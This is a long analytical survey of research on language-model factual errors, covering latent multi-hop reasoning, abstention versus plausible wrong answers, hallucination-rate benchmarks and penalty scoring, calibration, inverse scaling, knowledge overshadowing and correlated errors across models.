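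Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing, not merely hard to recall, because none of the eight answers was right for 91% to 98% of them. But a model can easily fail to produce a stored fact in eight tries. In *Inside-Out*, probes identified some right answers that hadn't appeared in 1,000 tries. The team also cites a difference in the hidden states between known and unknown facts. However, the probe is applied to the question and can only predict whether the model will answer correctly, not whether a failure comes from storage or recall.

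Only Calderon and colleagues gave models the source text, so only they could detect facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall from the question alone. To find out how many of the Arab-culture facts are missing from the models, researchers could give the same models each article up to the answer. If the models completed few of them, that would be good evidence that storage is the problem. Aijaz and colleagues accept that their results might reflect failed recall and argue that this makes no practical difference, but developers would need different remedies for failed recall and missing facts.

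### Facts that models can't combine

A model may recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap and defined it as the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer both steps separately. In the GPT-3 family, larger models improved faster on single facts than on two-step questions, so the gap did not shrink.

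Thinking makes such questions much easier because the model can write down the intermediate answer and then use it. Without thinking, the model has to rely on latent reasoning, which means finding the intermediate answer in its hidden states and looking up the second fact before it writes anything.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, either because that name often appears near hers or because it guesses a common host. To prevent such shortcuts, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text.

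Invented facts offer another way to rule out shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore underestimate how well models combine facts from pretraining.

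The order in which a model processes information may explain some of these failures. Hidden states pass through the layers in one direction, so a model can't combine two facts if it finds the intermediate answer after the layers that can retrieve the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled the two-step examples in training, but failed when it didn't, even though they knew both facts. The paper proposes a looped design, which sends hidden states through the same layers more than once.

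Scale improves two-step recall, but ordinary training develops this ability late. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models on a birth-year task. Every model got the one-step version right at least 99.1% of the time, but most were close to random guessing on the two-step version. Only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

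### Recent models without thinking

The strongest recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model had to give the answer immediately:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
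| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model was at or near chance.

Missing facts explain few of these failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions with thinking, but without thinking it did worse than Opus 4. When Greenblatt included tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem there, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, so it could follow the steps when it didn't have to recall the facts from its parameters.

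For the Opus 4 and Gemini figures, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which carry no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's fell to 17% and 5%. This suggests that thinking can help partly through the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. Calderon and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gekhman and others, who found that both the extra computation and the related facts a model writes down can help it recall single facts.

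Greenblatt couldn't turn off Gemini's thinking, so he counted any response that included thinking as wrong. He estimated a chance of slightly under 10% that hidden thinking had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports a broader test of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answering 43 benchmarks without chain-of-thought reasoning. It measures how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019, to roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5. Many of these tasks involve math or coding, so the trend isn't only about recalling facts.

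GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Rohan Subramani compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions. In one group, the model has to identify the inventor who gave a city's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version below describes the city less directly than the one before:

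| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's software reported no thinking tokens for any answer. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 answers per question and no error bars, and Subramani chose these examples because they were instructive. Even so, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions.

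Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's looped design, which gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. He says OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in more than one way. If looping is the main cause, even a much larger model of the ordinary design might not match Astra.

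## From declining to answer to plausible wrong answers

A model that can't produce a fact can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or give an answer that is probably wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), found that models moved from abstaining towards giving such answers between 2020 and 2023. The models it tested are now old, and the causes it points to have since changed.

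### Thirty-two models and five tasks

The team tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. Some were raw models, which had only been pretrained, and the rest had also been post-trained.

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
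| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings | 1,544 |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat a text | Length of the text and amount of change | 730 |

Every question came in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Software labelled each answer correct, incorrect or avoidant. In a separate survey, people estimated how hard the questions were, and the team used these estimates to put questions from all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, which means respondents expected about 35% of people to get it wrong.

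Newer models gave more correct answers, and all models tended to do worse on questions that people find harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest. A user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably assume that it can add 3,913 and 92, but that assumption wasn't safe with these models.

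Avoidance fell sharply over the same period and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced much of it. The models avoided hard questions little more often, if at all, than easy ones, even though they were more likely to get the hard ones wrong. Post-trained models were more consistent across the 15 wordings, although some wordings that helped with hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

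In a second survey, mostly non-expert participants judged whether the models' outputs were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They often accepted wrong answers to other questions, even when they could see that the question was hard. The published results are sorted by difficulty, not by model size, so they can't show whether larger models' errors are harder to catch.

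### Size and post-training pull the same way

Nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA, allow a cleaner comparison, because the models in each pair have the same size and pretraining but only one was post-trained. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers.

Scale had its own effect. Zhou and colleagues plotted the results against training computation, which reflects both parameters and data. As computation increased, raw models gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones. Among post-trained models, wrong answers didn't become less common.

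The label "avoidant" covers any text that doesn't answer the question, so it makes the raw models look more careful than they were. Most of their avoidant responses failed to address the question at all. A raw model that responds to an addition problem with another addition problem hasn't recognized a gap in its knowledge. Much of the fall in avoidance therefore comes from models learning to answer questions, which is an improvement. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they more often said they didn't know, but this happened too rarely to offset the overall decline.

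The study's title is slightly overstated, because small raw models weren't reliable in any useful sense. It is better supported that neither more scale nor the post-training of the time taught models to decline when they were likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that post-training usually penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

### Easy questions since then

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These are anecdotes, so they don't give an error rate.

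Some errors on easy questions come from how text is split into tokens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with answers as high as 7. Models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

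By 2026, there were some questions that the strongest models almost never missed, at least in one field. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped 30 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt v2 from its main index because seven leading models had each solved them in all five attempts. The best model scores 72% on the remaining 40, which would be about 84% on the full set. If errors were spread evenly, so that every model had an 84% chance of solving each problem, all 35 attempts at a problem would succeed only 0.2% of the time, and almost no problems would have been dropped.

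Zhou and colleagues looked for this kind of safe region and mostly failed to find one. But these problems are very hard for people, and the models could run code. The same models might still get questions wrong that anyone would call easy.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores 0, so guessing never does worse than declining.

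Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40, and 72 on average if it guesses. A leaderboard will rank it higher for guessing, even though it then gives an average of 28 wrong answers instead of none.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If each wrong answer costs one point, the guesser gets 60 + 12 − 28 = 44, and the model that declines still gets 60. Kalai and his co-authors propose choosing a confidence target t, stating it in the question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

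p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Declining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50%, penalty 1 | Target 75%, penalty 3 | Target 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

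"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It argues that adding a few specialized hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses, and it recommends that the main benchmarks penalize wrong answers.

The algebra is correct, but it shows only what the tests reward. How much those rewards have shaped real models depends on how closely developers train for such scores, which the paper doesn't measure. One of the paper's examples is consistent with such an effect. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

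### A benchmark that penalizes guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind for Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept the difficult ones. Models answer without search or other tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

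A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With c, p and i for the number of answers of each kind, and a for the number of questions the model declined:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

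The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It is almost the same as a ratio Zhou and colleagues used, wrong answers as a share of wrong and avoidant answers. The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The instructions don't mention this threshold, so a cautious model that declines at 60% confidence loses points even though it followed them.

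At first, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered more questions correctly (39%, compared with 36% for Claude).

Scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. In October, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. For the new version, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and corrected ambiguous ones. Index scores fell by 2 points on average. On the latest *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest index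 score, at 67.

Anthropic's safeguards make the "Fable" models on the leaderboard refuse some questions on sensitive subjects, so a refusal of this kind doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. The leaderboard's figures for these models are for a setup with a "fallback", which passes refused questions to another Claude model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

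### Wrong answers per 100 questions

Accuracy and hallucination rate together give the number that matters most to a user:

wrong answers per 100 questions = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

It also equals accuracy minus the index. The table uses whichever figures are available, and its last row comes from the newer test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
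|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives about half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. The rate asks what a model does with the questions it doesn't get right, and Fable 5.2 has only 21 of those per 100. (Because the published scores are rounded, its true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

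MiniCPM5-1B is at the other extreme. Suppose, for illustration, that it gets 5 questions in 100 right. A 1% rate on the other 95 means that it gives about one wrong answer and declines or only partly answers the remaining 94. It rarely misleads anyone, but it is also rarely useful. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful.

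The rate can also rise when a model improves. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 20 questions right, gets 40 wrong, and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If further training teaches it the answers to the 40 questions it declined, its rate rises to 100%, even though it now gets 60 right and still gets 40 wrong.

Which model is best depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its index score in October was no higher than that of the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48. If Argon's hallucination rate was the same then, it answered at most about half the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers, 79 per 100 questions, but also several more wrong ones, 12 per 100. It scores higher than Argon if each mistake loses one point, but if each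 loses nine, it scores 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than if it had declined to answer every question.

Developers now have some reason to care about both numbers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index. Another 5% is the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly on which it avoids giving a wrong answer. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, one more wrong guess lowers the index twice as much as one more right guess raises it. Guessing therefore raises the index on average only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

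### Same size, different habits

Models of similar size don't have similar hallucination rates, so size doesn't determine how often models decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than larger models from the Kimi K2 series because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

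Hallucination rates can differ greatly between large models. A blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes Artificial Analysis' June 2026 figures for two Chinese models, 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. The two use a similar number of parameters for each token (49 billion and about 40 billion), though DeepSeek's total of 1.6 trillion is about twice GLM's. The post treats the difference as evidence against building bigger models, but that doesn't follow, because the hallucination rate doesn't measure how much the bigger model knows.

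Models of different sizes can also have almost the same rate. In September 2026, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, whose names suggest 3 billion and 39 billion parameters, had rates of 12% and 13%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which also differ mainly in size, showed the same pattern on questions about things that don't exist.

Two versions of Google's Gemini come closest to a controlled comparison of habits. Early in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and an index score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% and 33. In answers per 100 questions:

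| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |

The newer version gave about as many right answers as Gemini 3 Pro and just over half as many wrong ones. It was also selective in what it declined to answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld 19 more answers at random, it would have lost about 11 right ones, but the newer version had only one fewer. Google hasn't disclosed the size of either model, so size may have changed too, but if it did, accuracy stayed almost the same.

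How often current models decline to answer seems to depend much more on post-training than on size. Size mainly affects how many questions they can answer. The effect of scale that Zhou and colleagues found in raw models is consistent with this, because those models were still learning to produce answers.

### Confidence and calibration

A model can decline selectively only if something in it distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from answers that are not. The probabilities it assigns to its answers may make this distinction. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right.

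*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If the answers a model gave a 70% probability were right only half the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, so training pushes the model to lower them. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reprints, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

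In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. GPT-4 was also well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but not after it. Post-training can therefore remove any benefit from size, so a chatbot's calibration can't be inferred from its parameter count.

Good calibration doesn't prevent wrong answers. A model that has no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it then names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and his co-authors show that a calibrated pretrained model must make errors like this on facts it has no way of learning. The result doesn't extend to a finished assistant, which can answer "I don't know".

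A model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily well calibrated, although Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as better calibrated. Their benchmark doesn't measure how confident a model is. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or only partly answered 62% of questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5, but when they gave an answer that was clearly right or wrong, Haiku was right 42% of the time and GPT-5 44%. Haiku therefore gave users far fewer wrong answers, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's. Haiku also had less knowledge to draw on, so these results don't show that it was worse at recognizing its gaps.

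Researchers could test this more directly by asking the same questions with stated confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the target rose, a model that can estimate its own chances of being right would answer fewer questions, dropping mostly the answers least likely to be right. A model that has merely learned to decline often would drop right and wrong answers alike.

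## Wrong answers that larger models learn and share

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write things that aren't true. A model can therefore get better at predicting text and worse at answering questions. In this invented example, most people who write about cracking their knuckles believe that it causes arthritis, which is a myth. The two models give different probabilities to what comes after "If you crack your knuckles a lot":

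| Continuation | Share of real texts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will get arthritis (false) | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing much will happen (true) | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Many other continuations, counted together | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| Average loss | | 1.36 | 0.95 |

The large model matches real text perfectly and has a much lower loss. But with greedy sampling, the small model gives the true answer and the large one repeats the myth. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance on a task gets worse as models grow.

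### Myths, proverbs and squirrels

One of the first examples came from TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of more than 800 questions that people may get wrong because of false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. According to *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* in Communications of the ACM, larger models generally gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones, and the models did far worse than people.

Other examples were hard to find. In 2022, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $100,000 for an important task on which larger models did worse. Nobody won the first or second prize, because no entry showed strongly enough that failing at the task would matter in the real world. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each. From these, the organizers identified four causes of inverse scaling:

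- Unwanted imitation: the model repeats errors in its training text, as on TruthfulQA.
- Strong habits: the model continues a familiar pattern even when the prompt asks for something else.
- Distractor tasks: the model does a similar task instead of the one in the prompt.
- Misleading examples: the prompt includes solved examples that share an accidental pattern, and the model follows the pattern.

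In a prize task called Memo Trap, the model must give an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, so a strong habit can cause errors. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind, in which the prompt requests a proverb that ends in "thoughts" and then supplies the opening, "Action speaks louder than". The right answer is "thoughts", but the usual proverb ends in "words".

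A very small model may not have learned the proverb, so it is not much more likely to write "words" than "thoughts". A larger one has learned the proverb well but doesn't follow the instruction reliably, so it writes "words". An even larger model may follow the instruction and write "thoughts". Accuracy would then fall and later rise as models grow, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling.

In 2023, Jason Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes on the prize tasks and found that many of the downward trends turned upwards at larger sizes. Giving the models one solved example or prompting them to reason step by step also reduced some of the failures. Prabhu cautioned that only some of the tasks showed a reversal.

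These trends come from models that are at least three years old. Developers have since put much more work into post-training and thinking, which should make it easier for models to follow an instruction like the one in Memo Trap. The prize tasks are therefore better evidence of how scaling can go wrong than of what the strongest models get wrong today. Some small models from 2023 still did badly on Memo Trap in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where Llama 2 7B got 29% of the proverbs right and Mistral 7B got 31%.

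James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen found a subtler case, involving the word "few". They tested models including GPT-2 and GPT-3 on more than 900 sentences, with pairs such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". Most squirrels gather nuts, so "nails" is the more sensible ending. All the models had trouble with "few", and larger ones did worse. Michaelov suggests that larger models have learned a stronger association between squirrels and nuts, which outweighs the effect of "few". He doesn't think they understand the word less well.

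### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Models can make similar errors with facts. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to name a famous singer in North Korea, answered Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. They call this knowledge overshadowing. The training text contains a common fact and a rare one that share most of their wording, and the model answers a question about the rare fact as if it were about the common one.

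They measure it with a relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives the common answer to the common question, where that answer is correct. R is HR divided by RR, so if a model gives the common answer to 45% of rare questions and 90% of common ones, R is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they could control how often each "fact" appeared. They found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

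R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one. L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that identifies the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" identifies the rare fact, so L is 7. S is the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to the data, changing one quantity at a time.

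The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones had a higher R. The team then used the fitted lines to predict how often fine-tuned models would make this mistake on questions in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for a rate of 50%, for example. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) also reported more overshadowing in larger models, based on five fine-tuned models from different families.

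The trend with size must eventually flatten or reverse. If R were 0.3 for a model with 1 billion parameters and rose by 0.1 with each doubling in size, it would reach 1 at 128 billion parameters. Beyond that, the model would have to give the common answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

The reason for the trend is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more and so merge rare facts into common ones. But the training data had at most about 20 million tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model could store more than 1,000 bits for each token, enough to hold all the data without compression. Their mathematical analysis covers popularity and length, but not model size.

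The results are consistent with the finding that larger models recall more rare facts, because overshadowing concerns rare facts that resemble common ones. A larger model might know about a greater number of obscure singers and still give the wrong answer when a question about one of them looks like a question about a politician.

In at least some cases, the model seems to have stored the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that hides a word such as "singer" from the model, checks which answers the model is then likely to give, and makes those answers less likely when the model is given the full question. Without changing the model's parameters, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on one set of questions from 21.6% to 49.5%. These errors look like recall failures, in which the model gives the common answer even though it could have given the correct one.

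Large commercial models sometimes make this kind of mistake too. When the team asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, it correctly answered 0%. Given a longer description of the box, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### Choosing the problems that large models missed

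A search for inverse scaling can appear to find it by chance. Suppose four large models and 20 small ones each have an 80% chance of answering any problem correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Two or more of the large models will be wrong on about 18% of the problems. If researchers select those problems, the large models will average 46% on them, while the small ones will still average about 80%. The gap would disappear if the same problems were given to new models with the same accuracy.

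*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) treats this as a serious problem. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of the problems, scoring 66.1% against 41.5%. The larger models did better on 715 others.

Hakim used the same answers to choose the 115 problems and to measure the gap. The significance tests don't correct for this, because they compare the two groups on problems chosen for the difference between them. A fairer method would choose the problems using half of the models and measure the gap on the other half, but Hakim reports no such check. The number of large models is also uncertain. Hakim counts 11 in the text but lists only four with at least 70 billion parameters, few enough for chance to strongly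 affect the gap.

Hakim argues that large models fail on these problems because they write too much. In a further experiment with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%. But any change of prompt could produce some of this effect. If the large models did unusually badly on the chosen problems partly by chance, they would tend to do better with a different prompt, and the small models worse.

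The grading may explain much of the rest. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, which is negative where the large models did better.

| Benchmark | Standard prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice. Their standard prompt didn't ask for the letter of an option, but the grader marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find one, so a large model could have explained the right answer in words and lost the point. The brief prompt did ask for a letter. On BoolQ, the standard prompt already asked for only "yes" or "no", and the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap.

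Hakim checked 200 answers by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But the sample was random, and grading errors would be more common among problems chosen because large models seemed to fail. The GSM8K result is harder to attribute to grading errors because its answers are numbers, but it covers only 13 problems.

### Counting every comparison

In October 2026, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues published a more careful search, *On the Limits of Scale*. They tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 29,386 questions from standard benchmarks. The models came from four families and ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters.

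For each question type, they compared every pair of models within a family. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They classified the pair as a case of inverse scaling if the result was at least 5 and the pair had answered at least 20 questions of that type.

One of the clearest cases involved a set of 150 jigsaw puzzle questions. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The smaller model correctly answered 45 questions that the larger one missed, and the reverse happened on 9. But the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't larger in every sense. Excluding models that use only some of their parameters for each token leaves 193 of the 375 cases.

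A difference of 5 can easily arise by chance. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will come out ahead by at least 5 about 16% of the time. Saxena and colleagues therefore counted the results in both directions and corrected for the number of comparisons they had made:

| Result | Smaller model ahead | Larger model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by at least 5 questions | 375 | 5,000 |
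| Significant after correction for all 10,434 comparisons | 16 | 2,478 |

Real inverse scaling therefore seems to exist in these models, but it is rare, and rarer still when the difference in size is greatest. In 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in a family, the smallest was ahead by at least 5 questions in only 9.

Thirteen types of question showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, and questions that require combining several views of a scene showed it in all four. Separate companies and institutes developed these families, so the repeated results are good evidence that something about the questions contributes to the effect. Some overlap would still occur by chance, because the largest family has 28 pairs of models to compare on each type of question.

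When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, with built-in thinking modes off, only 96 of the 375 cases still met the threshold. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only they had missed. These results don't show that reasoning fixed the other cases, because the smaller model got worse in 251 of the 375, and the typical difference between the two models fell from 8 questions to 0. A similar fall would be likely on any new test if many of the original cases were due to chance. Eighteen cases remained significant after correction, so chance can't explain them all.

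Some of the larger models' apparent errors came from flaws in the test. Three researchers checked 127 of the questions that only the smaller model had got right, and judged that 15.7% were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. A model can give the better answer to such a question and still be marked wrong.

Selection is less of a concern in the earlier work. The Inverse Scaling Prize organizers looked for tasks with a downward trend, but they also considered whether it appeared in many different models. Zhang and colleagues built their data before they knew how each model would do, so they did not pick items for showing the trend, although how far it extends is uncertain.

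### When different models give the same wrong answer

Larger models may also become more alike in their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used public leaderboard results for 71 models from Stanford University's HELM and 349 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

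On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

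More accurate models agreed more often. The table shows predictions from Kim and colleagues' statistical model for two models from different companies, with its other variables held constant. "More accurate" and "less accurate" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both less accurate | 52% | 39% |
| Both average | 60% | 40% |
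| Both more accurate | 74% | 45% |

The effect is large on HELM and small on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, two models with the same basic design agree about 8 points more often than two with different designs. This difference is larger than the one between more accurate pairs and average pairs. Models of similar size also share more errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity on all questions, including those that models got right. Two accurate models will agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

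κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

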